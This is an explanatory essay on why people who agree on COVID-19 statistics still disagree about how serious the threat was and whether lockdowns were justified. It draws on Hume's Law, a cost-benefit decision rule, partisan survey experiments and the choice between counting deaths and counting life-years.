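# Why people who accept the same facts disagree about how serious a risk is and what to do about it

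## From an accepted figure to a policy verdict

People who accept the same death counts, fatality rates and epidemic models often disagree about how serious a threat is and what a government should do about it. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and public health researchers all study this disagreement, which arises over many hazards and often persists even when more data become available. The disagreement over COVID-19 is unusually well documented because researchers ran surveys and experiments and published cost-benefit studies while it was going on. Much of it concerned the severity of the disease, meaning how bad people judged the threat to be. Statistics inform judgements of severity, but no single statistic is equivalent to one.

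In May 2020, two writers in the British magazine *Prospect* disagreed about the UK government's order, two months earlier, that people stay at home, though neither challenged the official figures. Thomas Poole, a professor at the London School of Economics, defended the order in *A new relationship between power and liberty* (2020). He argued that the state has a "cardinal duty to ensure the safety of the public", and that only law can secure the social conditions in which people live freely. Jonathan Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, replied three days later in *The only coherent position is locking down without limit* (2020) that the government had no case for coercion at all. Part of his argument was that the government's own intensive care numbers showed the danger of overwhelmed hospitals had become remote. Earlier that spring, in a BBC interview that the online magazine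 UnHerd transcribed, he had agreed that the disease was serious but asked whether it was serious enough to justify confining most of the population.

### The pandemic and its figures

COVID-19 spreads when people come together. According to a timeline by the news site Rappler, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of pneumonia cases "of unknown cause" in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019, and China sealed off the city on 23 January 2020. WHO's *A year without precedent* (2020) reports that the organization declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm, on 30 January. By 6 March countries had recorded more than 100,000 cases. Italy locked down its north and then the whole country.

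The British government advised people on 16 March to isolate when ill and keep their distance from others, then imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The regulations for England followed on 26 March. Prospect's *Taking liberties* describes an 11-page law that forbade everyone to leave home without a "reasonable excuse" and banned gatherings of more than two people.

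Governments elsewhere chose from much the same measures. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (Oxman, Selstø and colleagues, 2025) lists testing, quarantine, contact tracing, masks, travel limits and the closure of schools and businesses, and notes that some of these were recommendations and others mandates. People argued most fiercely about restrictions, the compulsory limits on contact, and especially about lockdowns, the strictest restrictions. For most of 2020 there was no vaccine to use instead. WHO first listed a vaccine for emergency use, Pfizer-BioNTech's, on 31 December 2020, and had listed four more by 7 May 2021, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021).

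Researchers usually measure how deadly COVID-19 is by its infection fatality rate, the share of all infected people, tested or not, who die. They estimate it by checking blood samples for antibodies to find how many people have been infected, then dividing deaths by that number. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) drew on 718 surveys that reported results by age. For the period before vaccines, it put the rate at 0.0023% at age 7, 0.06% at 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20% at 90. An infected 90-year-old was therefore almost 9,000 times as likely to die as an infected seven-year-old. Countries with older populations had higher overall rates, and the overall rate varied more than thirtyfold across 190 countries and territories. Two people can therefore quote correct figures that describe very different risks if one is thinking of a primary school and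 the other of a nursing home.

Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They include people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis and people who died because health care and other services broke down. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

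Neither number shows what a lockdown achieved, because that requires knowing the counterfactual, what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry used modelling to estimate the effect of an earlier lockdown. It concluded that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week sooner than the real one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. Unlike a count of registered deaths, this estimate depends on a model of how the virus would have spread under a policy that the government did not adopt.

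### Why no statistic contains a verdict

Even if two people agree on every figure so far, including the modelled one, those figures alone do not establish whether the government ought to have locked down. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality move without comment from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that most twentieth-century readers took him to be stating what is now called Hume's Law, the logical rule that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant this. On one narrower reading, he meant that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling, and may then reason properly from facts to particular moral conclusions. For policy arguments, what matters is the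 logical rule, whether or not Hume intended it.

The rule that an "ought" cannot be inferred from facts alone needs careful wording, because its crude form is false. From "deaths doubled this week" one may validly infer "either deaths doubled this week or the schools ought to close", which contains an "ought" that the premise lacks. The logician Arthur Prior published counterexamples of this type in 1960. The philosopher Gillian Russell later proved a version of the rule that survives them (the proof is in a journal article, *How to prove Hume's Law* (Russell 2022), and a book followed in 2023). Pigden (2025) explains the idea in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of the book. If the factual premises are true and only the standard that marks some outcomes as ideal changes, the premises stay true because they do not depend on that standard. A genuine "ought" claim can become false, so the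 premises cannot guarantee it. The sentence about schools can be inferred only because, once deaths have doubled, it is true under every standard, and so it gives no guidance about schools. The inference would work just as well with "the schools ought to stay open" in its second half.

Pigden points out that Russell's method also proves that no substantive claim about the future follows from claims about the past, yet nobody concludes that claims about the future are neither true nor false. So the gap between "is" and "ought" does not make a verdict on lockdown a matter of taste, which people who quote Hume in policy arguments tend to miss. Getting from the facts to the verdict takes a further premise, which someone has to state and defend. Forecasts also need one, since last month's death count does not entail next month's.

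British ministers began the pandemic by blurring the line between scientific evidence and policy decisions. From late February 2020 they promised to "follow the science", but by the end of the year they had dropped the phrase. *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* explains that they did so because it had become obvious that the government sometimes departed from its scientific advisers' recommendations. A hospital system that must choose between cancer care and COVID-19 care faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Trial data help in designing the options, but *New Frontiers in Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that defining the "best outcome" remains a political and ethical choice.

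The value premise is often expressed in a single adjective. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, concluding that infections were rising so fast that holding back would have led to an "unacceptable" number of deaths. Sumption could accept the causal claim that many more people would have died and still dispute the word "unacceptable", which is a judgement about how much those deaths matter compared with the burdens of the lockdown.

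### Five kinds of premise

The division between facts and values is too coarse, though, because much of what people call "the facts" consists of predictions and claims about causes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the premises in recorded debates into five kinds: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value claims.

A family argument is enough to show them all. In The Week's *COVID debates are more than just science vs. misinformation*, the journalist W. James Antle III describes a friend who, before there were vaccines, travelled home for Christmas but decided not to visit his 93-year-old grandmother. Antle finds this perfectly reasonable. He also finds the opposite reasonable, since a woman of 93 may not have many Christmases left. Anyone arguing the matter through would need premises like these:

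| Kind of premise | What it states | In the argument about the grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a word covers | Talking through an open window counts as a visit. |
| Current fact | What is true now | The virus is circulating in her town, and about one in five infected people of her age die. |
| Forecast | What will be true | A vaccine will reach her by spring. |
| Causal claim | What leads to what | If he avoids company for ten days beforehand, he is unlikely to infect her. |
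| Value claim | What is good, and how much it matters | Another Christmas together is worth a small chance of killing her. |

Two grandsons who feel the same way about their grandmother could disagree about visiting her only because their vaccine forecasts differ. Staying away means missing a few months of visits if a vaccine is coming by spring, but it may mean never seeing her again if none is coming. But suppose they agree on the forecast and on everything else that is measurable, and estimate that a visit has a 1% chance of infecting her. With a fatality rate of 20%, the chance that the visit kills her is one in 500. They can agree on that figure and still disagree about whether to go, and further measurement will not resolve their disagreement.

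The same sorting applies to much of the *Prospect* exchange. Sumption describes lockdown as "house imprisonment", which is close to a definition, and his argument relies heavily on it. He states as fact that the loss of life is very small except among people with serious vulnerabilities. He makes two causal claims, that those people can protect themselves by isolating voluntarily and that lockdown only postpones infections. He forecasts that an effective vaccine "may never happen". He combines the postponement claim with the forecast to reach his main conclusion, that the only coherent policies are a lockdown without end and no lockdown.

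The argument's weak point was its forecast about a vaccine. WHO listed one seven months later, and anyone who had expected one could coherently have supported a third policy, holding infections down until it came. Neither that disagreement nor Poole's best reply had to be about liberty. Poole replied that people cannot always act on their own view of the risk, and that doing so is easier for a retired Supreme Court judge than for an employee of Wetherspoons, the British pub chain. Sumption's claim that risking one's health "harms only those who are willing to take the risk" holds only if unwilling people can stay out of the way. Whether pub staff could afford to do so in 2020 is a matter of fact. Separating out these factual disputes still leaves open how many additional deaths are serious enough to justify suspending liberty, which Sumption himself calls a political question.

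### A simple decision rule

To see how the premises combine, it helps to put them into the simplest rule that yields a verdict. Adopt a measure if

D × p × V > C

where D is the number of deaths to expect without the measure, p the share of them that the measure prevents, V the value one places on each death prevented, and C the measure's cost. Sumption's own test has nearly this form. He asks how serious the threat is, whether lockdown reduces it, and whether the collateral damage outweighs the benefit.

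Each letter stands for a different kind of premise. D is a forecast that depends on the number of infections as well as the fatality rate. At an accepted rate of 0.5%, 50,000 people will die if 10 million catch the virus, and 20,000 if 4 million do. The share p is a causal claim that depends on what would happen without the policy. V is a value claim, although economists estimate such values from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. C combines a forecast of economic damage with judgements about what to count, such as a lost term of school, and at what price.

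Suppose a measure costs 40 billion euros and would prevent 40% of the 50,000 deaths otherwise expected in an epidemic. It would save 20,000 lives, so it breaks even at 2 million euros for each death prevented. Marta values preventing a death at 3 million, which makes the benefit 60 billion, so she adopts the measure. Jonas values it at 1 million, which makes the benefit 20 billion, so he rejects it. They accept the same forecast, effect and cost, and disagree purely about values.

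Better evidence then shows that the measure prevents only 20% of the deaths. It now saves 10,000 lives, and the break-even value rises to 4 million. Marta's benefit falls to 30 billion, so she now opposes the measure, although she values each death prevented as much as before. Her verdict switches when the share of deaths prevented is about 27%. For Jonas, the benefit would match the cost if the measure prevented 80% of the deaths, or if it prevented 40% in a much worse epidemic with 100,000 expected deaths. A third person, who values each death prevented at 5 million, would still support the measure at 20%. She reaches the verdict Marta began with, but from different beliefs about both the effect and the value, so a verdict alone does not reveal which premises a person holds.

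In practice, p was the number people knew least about. Oxman and colleagues report that by April 2022 researchers had registered 3,571 trials of COVID-19 drugs but only 35 of non-drug measures. Estimates for school closures came largely from models and non-randomised studies, and the models gave different results. One assumption that helped to justify closures was that children were twice as likely as adults to pass on the virus, but later studies found little or no difference. A parent who had supported closures because of that assumption had good reason to reconsider, without caring any less about the deaths.

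### Fairness, rights and uncertainty

The rule adds up deaths and euros without regard to who bears them. A cost of 40 billion euros takes 1,000 euros from each person if 40 million adults share it equally, but 20,000 from each if it falls on 2 million people who lose their work. C is the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same verdict, yet many people who would accept the first would refuse the second. Oxman and colleagues accordingly list the effect on equity separately from economic consequences. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry defended the lockdown but criticised all four UK governments for paying too little attention to its impact on vulnerable and disadvantaged people, and on children's schooling and health.

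Rights fit the rule badly for a different reason. A person may hold that the state must never confine healthy people, and for that person no value of V makes the measure permissible. Sumption does not go so far. He says that liberty is not an absolute value and that public policy contains "only pros and cons", so he is in effect willing to count lost liberty in C and give it a large weight. Poole objects to this way of counting liberty from the opposite side. He denies that liberty must shrink whenever state power grows, because he thinks people are free only within a social order that law maintains. In his view, recording a restriction purely as a loss of liberty misdescribes it.

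The rule also treats an uncertain estimate as if it were a known figure. Suppose Marta thinks the measure is equally likely to prevent 40% or 20% of deaths. On average it prevents 30%, or 15,000 deaths, worth 45 billion euros to her, so under the rule she should go ahead for an expected gain of 5 billion. But she has an even chance of gaining 20 billion or losing 10 billion, and a cautious person might value that gamble less than a certain gain of 5 billion.

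Many people would appeal to the precautionary principle, which Oxman and colleagues describe as calling for proportionate precautions against urgent and credible threats of serious harm. They accept that an emergency may justify compulsory measures whose balance of benefit and harm is still unclear, provided the authorities admit the uncertainty. But they stress that someone must first judge how urgent, credible and serious the threat is, and they want the public to share in that judgement with experts. Both an epidemic and a lockdown can do serious harm, so two cautious people may still favour opposite policies.

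## How far people agreed on the facts

In the example, Marta and Jonas were given the same forecast. Real people get their figures from the news, politicians and friends, and they may not believe what they hear. On the Iraq war and the state of the economy, supporters of rival American parties have often believed much the same facts but drawn opposite conclusions. On COVID-19 they also disagreed about many of the facts, and this disagreement lasted throughout the period researchers studied.

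### The same facts about a war

The clearest case of people agreeing on the facts but disagreeing about what they meant comes from the Iraq war. Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, surveyed the same students repeatedly as the war went on. They measured separately what the students believed had happened, how they interpreted it, and what they thought of the government's handling of the war. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, whichever party they favoured. Their interpretations split by party, and their opinions of the war followed their interpretations. The better-informed students were also better at finding interpretations that supported the views they already held, so more knowledge would not have brought them together.

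One of the interpretations concerned American casualties, which people could call small, moderate, large or very large (Parker-Stephen 2013, *Tides of Disagreement*). Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were far more likely than Democrats to call the number moderate and far less likely to call it very large. A casualty figure is large only by some standard, such as the toll of an earlier war or the losses a person thinks the war's aims could justify, so two people can agree on the figure and apply different standards without either being mistaken.

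Another item in the study is harder to accept as an interpretation. The American government justified the invasion by saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers found none. Gaines and colleagues treated the failure to find weapons as the fact, and the belief that Iraq had hidden or moved them beforehand as an interpretation of it. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) classifies the same belief as a misperception, meaning a factual belief that clear evidence and expert opinion do not support. It relies on the Duelfer Report, the official account of the weapons search, which the Bush administration did not directly dispute. This classification is better, because whether Iraq hid or moved weapons does not depend on anyone's standards. Students who disagreed about it disagreed about a fact. The casualty ratings are better evidence that people who accept the same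 number can still disagree.

People can also agree on an event and disagree about who caused it. In *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning*, Bisgaard (2019) ran four experiments in the United States and Denmark, randomly giving people good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different parties revised their views of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for good results and blamed somebody else for bad ones. Credible arguments that the government was, or was not, responsible for the economy made little difference, because people found the same argument strong or weak depending on whether the news was good or bad. When Bisgaard asked open questions that did not mention the government, people still gave explanations that suited their party.

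The partisans in Bisgaard's experiments disagreed about a causal claim, and people can do the same in an epidemic. Two people may agree that deaths fell in May, but one may credit the lockdown and the other the caution of people who had already stopped going out.

The most recent experiments on this subject gave everyone the same figures. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, told American partisans that unemployment had fallen from 5.0% to 4.8% and inflation from 2.1% to 1.9%, and asked whether things had got better, got worse or stayed about the same. The question mentioned President Obama for some people and that year's Republican Congress for others. In the larger of the two samples, 62% said unemployment had got better when the question named their own side, and 46% when it named the other. The smaller sample gave a similar result for inflation but an uncertain one for unemployment.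 Roush and Sood do not claim to know why naming a party changed the answers. Some people may have thought a fall of 0.2 points too small to count, and others may have answered to support their party.

Clear evidence limits how far partisans' interpretations can differ. Parker-Stephen compared 202 American polls taken between 1986 and 2011 with the economic figures of the time. Supporters and opponents of the president's party disagreed most about the economy when the indicators were mixed, as in July 2006, when employment and incomes looked good but prices and output did not. They disagreed less when nearly all the indicators were good, as in February 1998, or nearly all were bad. The evidence about COVID-19 was similarly mixed, because the disease was much more dangerous for the old than for the young.

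### Accepting, knowing and expecting

People can agree on the facts of an epidemic in several senses. They may accept a published figure as accurate, know what the figure is, or expect the same thing to happen next. None of these guarantees the others. For example, someone can know the official death toll but think hospitals inflated it, or trust the toll without knowing what it is.

About three quarters of Americans rejected the official COVID-19 death count in mid-April 2020, so people arguing about the risk could not assume they agreed on it. *Republicans Still Skeptical of COVID-19 Lethality* (Ritter, 2020) reports surveys conducted that March and April by the polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism. By mid-April, 48% of adults thought the count was too low, 26% too high and 25% accurate. Half of Republicans thought it was too high, against 5% of Democrats,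 while 72% of Democrats thought it was too low. The evidence favored the Democrats' view. Deaths not linked to COVID-19 were surging, many of them among people who died at home without treatment, and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, told the Senate that the true toll was almost certainly higher.

Democrats and Republicans could agree on subjects that politicians had left alone. In the same surveys, 88% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans knew that people could catch the virus from contaminated surfaces. On whether COVID-19 was deadlier than seasonal flu, the parties were already far apart in March and moved further apart by mid-April. The share of Democrats who thought so rose from 74% to 87%, while the Republican share went from 42% to 40%. In *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 Americans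 on 20–23 March 2020, when the first state shutdowns were starting. Democrats already put the death toll higher than Republicans did, and they worried more. These differences remained after adjusting for local deaths and people's news sources.

Neither Democrats nor Republicans knew the COVID-19 figures well. Brookings' *How misinformation is distorting COVID policies and behaviors* describes a survey of about 35,000 American adults that the investment firm Franklin Templeton and Gallup conducted between July and December 2020. The average respondent thought that people under 25 accounted for about 8% of COVID-19 deaths. The real share was about 0.1%, while people aged 65 and over accounted for about 80%. Democrats overestimated the under-25 share by more than Republicans did, even after the researchers adjusted for age, race, education and region.

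In December the same survey asked what percentage of infected people had needed to go to hospital. The true figure was uncertain. Blood samples from dialysis patients implied that 27.4 million Americans had caught the virus by July. There had been about 469,000 hospital admissions, which gives a rate of 1.7%. A model from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, estimated 53 million infections and 2.4 million admissions, a rate of 4.5%. The researchers accepted any answer from 1% to 5%, and only 18% of adults gave one. More than a third said that at least half of infected people needed hospital, which would have meant some 26 million patients on the CDC's estimate of infections. People who did well on a short test of numerical skill answered correctly more often (34%), but the gap between the parties remained among them.

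People in France, like those in the United States, misjudged the risk. *Beliefs and Risk Perceptions About COVID-19* describes two surveys during the French lockdown that asked people to estimate the infection fatality rate and their own chance of catching the disease. Perceived risks were high in the first survey and higher in the second, which took place about two weeks before the lockdown ended.

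Democrats and Republicans did not always err in their usual directions. In August 2021 Gallup asked 3,158 adults what share of unvaccinated and of vaccinated people had been in hospital with COVID-19. Rothwell and Witters (2021), in *U.S. Adults' Estimates of COVID-19 Hospitalization Risk*, calculate that the true share was below 1% for both groups. The median Democrat said 33% for unvaccinated people and 1% for vaccinated people, and the median Republican said 10% and 3%. Democrats exaggerated the danger of the disease more, while Republicans exaggerated the danger that remained after vaccination. Rothwell and Witters used each person's two answers to calculate how much protection that person thought the vaccines gave. The median was 88% among Democrats, 50% among Republicans and zero among unvaccinated Republicans. In careful studies, the protection was about 95%.

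| Statement | Democrats who agreed | Republicans who agreed | Best evidence | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 is deadlier than seasonal flu. | 87% | 40% | True | Ritter, April 2020 |
| The official death count is too high. | 5% | 50% | Almost certainly too low | Ritter, April 2020 |
| Flu has killed more people this year than COVID-19. | 13% | 41% | False | Brookings, September 2020 |
| At least half of infected people need hospital. | 41% | 28% | 1% to 5% | Brookings, December 2020 |
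| At least half of unvaccinated people have been in hospital with COVID-19. | 41% | 22% | Below 1% | Rothwell and Witters, August 2021 |

These mistakes were correlated with views about policy. Brookings reports that people who overestimated the risk to the young, or the chance of being hospitalized, were more likely to want schools and restaurants closed. According to *The new normal*, people who wrongly thought that COVID-19 was the main cause of death in the United States in 2020 more strongly supported keeping restrictions after vaccination. So did people who did not know that Britain defined a COVID-19 death as any death within 28 days of a positive test. These correlations cannot establish whether the mistakes or the policy views came first, since people who want schools closed may look for frightening numbers.

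People find it harder to agree on a forecast than on a recorded figure, because they can't look the answer up. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,000 American adults on 4–7 April 2020 for *Polarization and Public Health*. They told respondents how many COVID-19 cases the country had recorded by the end of March and asked how many new ones it would confirm in April. On average, strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 and strong Republicans about 174,000. The country confirmed about 902,000, so both predictions were much further from the actual number than from each other. Allcott and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the low predictions, including that people misunderstand exponential growth.

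Allcott and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the parties reflected sincere beliefs. People sometimes answer survey questions to support their party, which researchers call partisan cheerleading, and earlier experiments had found that paying for accuracy often shrinks partisan differences on factual questions. Allcott and colleagues told about half of their participants that ten people drawn at random would each receive up to $100, minus a dollar for each percentage point of error. The gap did not shrink. The incentive was weak, worth at most a dollar to the average participant, but it did narrow the gap on an openly political question in the same survey. This makes it more likely that supporters of the two parties really expected the epidemic to go differently.

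### How long the gap lasted

In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) collected 13,334 survey responses about COVID-19 in five rounds from April 2020 to February 2021, asking about precautions, worries and expectations. The differences between Democrats and Republicans did not fade over that period, even as information about the virus improved. Democrats predicted more deaths than Republicans did in every round. They also rated their own chance of catching the virus higher, although they were taking more precautions.

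Fan and colleagues looked separately at respondents who were 65 or older or had a medical condition that raised their risk, who made up 57% of the sample. The partisan gap in this group was about as wide as among everyone else, and just as stable. High-risk Democrats remained about ten percentage points more likely than high-risk Republicans to avoid seeing friends. If the gap had come from a lack of motivation to find things out, the people in most danger should have converged first. Party loyalty strongly affects perceived risk for reasons that lie partly outside the facts, and a strong personal interest in being right was evidently not enough to overcome its influence.

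The gap was small, and often too small to distinguish from zero, among people who followed news outlets on both sides of the political divide. Among Democrats, 46% regularly watched Fox News, and 42% of Republicans used a more liberal outlet as well as Fox. Fan and colleagues conclude that information matters. It may, but people choose their own news, and those who follow both sides may have been less partisan to begin with. The survey cannot show whether mixed news itself narrowed the gap.

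By February 2021, when most businesses and local governments required masks indoors, the difference between the parties in mask-wearing had shrunk greatly, but their expectations about the epidemic had not converged to the same extent. Rules can lead people with different beliefs to behave the same way, so a narrowing gap in behaviour is poor evidence that people have come to agree on the facts.

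### What happened when people received the facts

Researchers cannot tell from surveys whether false beliefs cause opinions about policy or merely accompany them. They can test this by giving accurate information to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of others. The introduction to *Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic* describes the possible results. If people hold false beliefs because they have seen different information, giving them the same accurate information should reduce their errors. If their beliefs are part of their identity, the information may have no effect, or each side may interpret it in its own way.

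In 2005 and 2006 Nyhan and Reifler had people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some with a correction added. The corrections often failed to persuade readers whose politics fitted the claim, and in several cases those readers came to believe it more firmly, which Nyhan and Reifler called a backfire effect. In *Right and Left Are Seeing Two Different Worlds*, published in the online magazine Persuasion, the philosopher Dan Williams writes that later studies have generally not reproduced this effect and that people who meet good evidence tend to move towards it, even when it goes against their own side. Correcting people's beliefs does not always change their opinions. Nyhan and Reifler's review of earlier work includes one study in which facts about education policy changed what people wanted the government to spend, and another in which correcting people's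 estimates of the number of immigrants barely changed their attitudes to immigration.

The Franklin Templeton–Gallup researchers ran the most directly relevant experiment in December 2020. They randomly assigned each person to read one of nine accurate texts, averaging 44 words, and then asked about policies such as opening schools for in-person teaching. The alarming texts included a report of a record 171,376 new cases on 13 November. The reassuring ones included the CDC's figure of 192 deaths among children aged 14 and younger, 0.09% of all deaths from the virus, and the economist Emily Oster's finding that infection rates among students and teachers were similar to those in the surrounding county.

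Support for open schools depended a good deal on which text people read, ranging from 43% to 60% among people who had voted for Joe Biden and from 64% to 80% among Donald Trump's voters. Brookings points out that the gap between the two groups is 37 points if Biden voters read only the most alarming text and Trump voters only the most reassuring, but 4 points if they swap texts.

The 4-point gap is between Biden voters who read something reassuring and Trump voters who read something alarming, so it does not measure how much people disagree once they share the facts. The gap between voters who read the same text was probably much larger. It was 21 points if one text produced the lowest support in both parties, and 20 points if another produced the highest in both. Support within each party varied by 16 or 17 points between its extremes, so on this reading the information shifted both groups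 by about the same amount and left the gap between them almost unchanged.

A quotation from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body of children's doctors, moved Biden voters most towards open schools. It said that policy should start from the goal of getting students back into classrooms. This was a recommendation from a respected authority rather than a statistic, and it already included a judgement about what matters. The experiment therefore measured the effect of facts mixed with expert advice, and the effect of facts alone may well be smaller.

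Other experiments each corrected a specific mistake. In the summer of 2020 the same researchers showed some people COVID-19 death figures for the young only, and others the figures for both young and old. Those who saw both were more willing to reopen daycare centres and restaurants before a vaccine arrived. An experiment in March 2020 addressed the error that may have spoiled the forecasts in Allcott and colleagues' survey. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of American cases on each day from 17 to 23 March. Half of them first read that many people wrongly expect cases to rise by the same number each day, and that cases were actually doubling every three days. At that rate cases quadruple in six days, but someone who expects the second three days to add only as many cases as the first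 will predict that they triple. The instruction made participants' estimates curve upwards more steeply and increased their support for social distancing.

Neither experiment gave people a fatality rate, although the deaths by age come close to one. Both show that at least some opinions rested on mistakes about the epidemic and that a few sentences could change those opinions. They do not show that the two parties ended up closer together.

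### How much of the gap shared facts would remove

The surveys allow a rough estimate of how much of a gap in behaviour between two groups a belief could explain. A belief can explain part of the gap only if the groups differ in that belief and the belief is linked to the behaviour. The estimate is the size of the difference in belief multiplied by the strength of that link. The sizes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

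In Allcott and colleagues' data, strong Democrats reported reducing their contact with others by 0.18 standard deviations more than strong Republicans did. They also predicted 0.24 standard deviations more cases for April, but each extra standard deviation in predicted cases went with only 0.066 standard deviations more distancing. The different forecasts could therefore account for about 0.016 standard deviations (0.24 × 0.066), less than a tenth of the gap. Beliefs about personal risk could account for much more. Asked how likely they were to catch the virus if they did no distancing at all, strong Democrats said 60.5% on average and strong Republicans 49.6%, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation in this belief went with 0.323 standard deviations more distancing, so it could account for about 0.11 standard deviations, or about three fifths of the gap.

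That estimate of three fifths is probably too high, because some people who stay at home will rate the danger highly to justify doing so. Imprecise answers, however, lower the estimate. Fan and colleagues' figures suggest that beliefs matter less, at least beliefs about the chance of serious illness after infection. Democrats put that chance 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than Republicans did, and each additional standard deviation went with a drop of 5 to 7.6 percentage points in the share of people comfortable eating indoors at a restaurant. The difference in belief could therefore account for at most 1.5 points of a partisan gap of 10 to 20 points.

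These calculations concern what people did, and policy opinions may not follow the same pattern. In March 2020, for instance, Democrats and Republicans did not differ over restricting domestic travel, although Gadarian and colleagues found that they already differed over the death toll and cancelling public events. The experiment with short texts suggests that Biden and Trump voters would still have been about 20 points apart on schools if everyone had been given the same information.

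Many people had the statistics badly wrong, but agreeing on them would probably have removed only a small part of the disagreement. Agreeing on the risk of infection without precautions would have removed more, perhaps up to half of the difference in how far people kept apart. But that risk is a counterfactual, and it depended on each person's town, work and household as well as on the virus, so no agency could publish one figure for everybody to accept.

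## Counting deaths, life-years and money

People who agree on every figure about an epidemic still have to decide which figure to judge it by. One threat can be worse than another by death count but less serious by fatality rate or years of life lost, even when all the figures are accurate. Choosing one of these as the measure of severity is a judgment about what matters, which people often make without noticing.

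### Choosing what to count

Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly riskier when measured by deaths per employee (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997, *Science, Values, and Risk*). Both trends were possible because each miner was producing far more coal. If output per miner doubles while each miner's risk of dying rises by 5%, deaths per ton fall by almost half.

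Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that deaths per ton is the better measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per employee. An energy planner and a labour leader can therefore read the same accident reports and disagree about whether mining has become safer. The ranking of technologies for generating electricity also depends on how one defines risk.

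Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive danger, argues in Science News' *Risky Business* that the choice of measure reveals the values of the person choosing. Counting deaths per million people treats a death at 20 and a death at 90 as equal, while measuring lost life expectancy gives more weight to the young, who have more years to lose.

Suppose that one epidemic will kill 10,000 older people who each have 10 years left to live, another will kill 3,000 younger people who each have 40 years left, and a government can prevent only one of them. The first is more than three times as bad if the government counts deaths, but the second is worse if it counts life-years, because 120,000 years of remaining life would be lost, compared with 100,000 in the first.

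Many economists would also discount the future, which means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a common rate of 3% a year, 10 years of life count as 8.5 and 40 years count as 23.1. The totals become about 85,000 for the older victims and 69,000 for the younger ones, so the epidemic among older people is worse again, even though the facts about both epidemics are the same. The idea that a year of life in the 2060s should count for less than a year of life now is a value premise, though analysts usually treat it as a technical setting.

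### COVID-19 by several measures

*Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2021) uses official counts of 88,243 American COVID-19 deaths between 1 February and 30 May 2020, or about one for every 3,700 people in the country. The rate was one in 226 among people aged 85 and over, and one in 3 million among children under 15, of whom 20 died.

People often described COVID-19 as a threat to the old because about four fifths of those who died were 65 or older. That description fits deaths better than life-years. People under 65 accounted for 19% of the deaths but 36% of the expected years of life lost, discounted at 3%. People aged 85 and over accounted for 33% of the deaths but 15% of the life-years lost.

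These shares assume that the victims would otherwise have lived as long as other people of their age. Robinson and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and note that 93% of the death records listed more than one cause. If many victims were already seriously ill, fewer life-years were lost, but the number of deaths was the same.

A disease may seem less serious to someone who judges it by its fatality rate. Joffe (2021), a doctor in children's intensive care, explains in *COVID-19* why he stopped supporting lockdowns. His reasons include a median infection fatality rate of 0.23%, which is at the low end of a disputed range, and the much higher risk to people of 70 and over. At 0.23%, an infected person has a 1 in 435 chance of dying, and many people take that to mean the disease is not very serious.

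But a country's death toll also depends on how many people catch the disease. *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, 2020) modelled an American epidemic in which 188 million people caught the virus despite social distancing and 0.5% of them died. An infected person in that model has, on average, a 199 in 200 chance of surviving, yet 940,000 people die. At Joffe's lower rate, the same number of infections would still kill about 430,000 people. Someone deciding whether to go to a wedding can sensibly look at the individual risk, but a health ministry has to look at the total.

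Comparisons with influenza often mislead because they leave out how many people catch each disease. Suppose two diseases each kill 0.1% of the people who catch them. One is familiar, so many people are immune and only 10% of a population of 330 million catches it in a year. The other is new, and 60% catches it. The familiar disease kills 33,000 people and the new one kills 198,000. Calling the new disease "no deadlier than flu" is correct per infection but badly misleading about the number of deaths.

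Whether COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza pandemic ranks as worse also depends on the measure. The 1918 pandemic killed an estimated 675,000 Americans, according to the online economics library Econlib. In Thunström and colleagues' model, COVID-19 without social distancing kills about 2.2 million, more than three times as many. But the United States had only about 103 million people in 1918, so the share of the population killed is almost the same in both cases, roughly two thirds of one percent. Measured by life-years lost, the 1918 pandemic was worse, because it killed unusually many young adults.

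### What people will pay for a little more safety

None of these measures shows how much a country should give up to prevent the loss. To compare lives with costs, economists usually express both in money, which requires a value for each death prevented, the V in the simple decision rule. The standard choice is the value of a statistical life, the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death.

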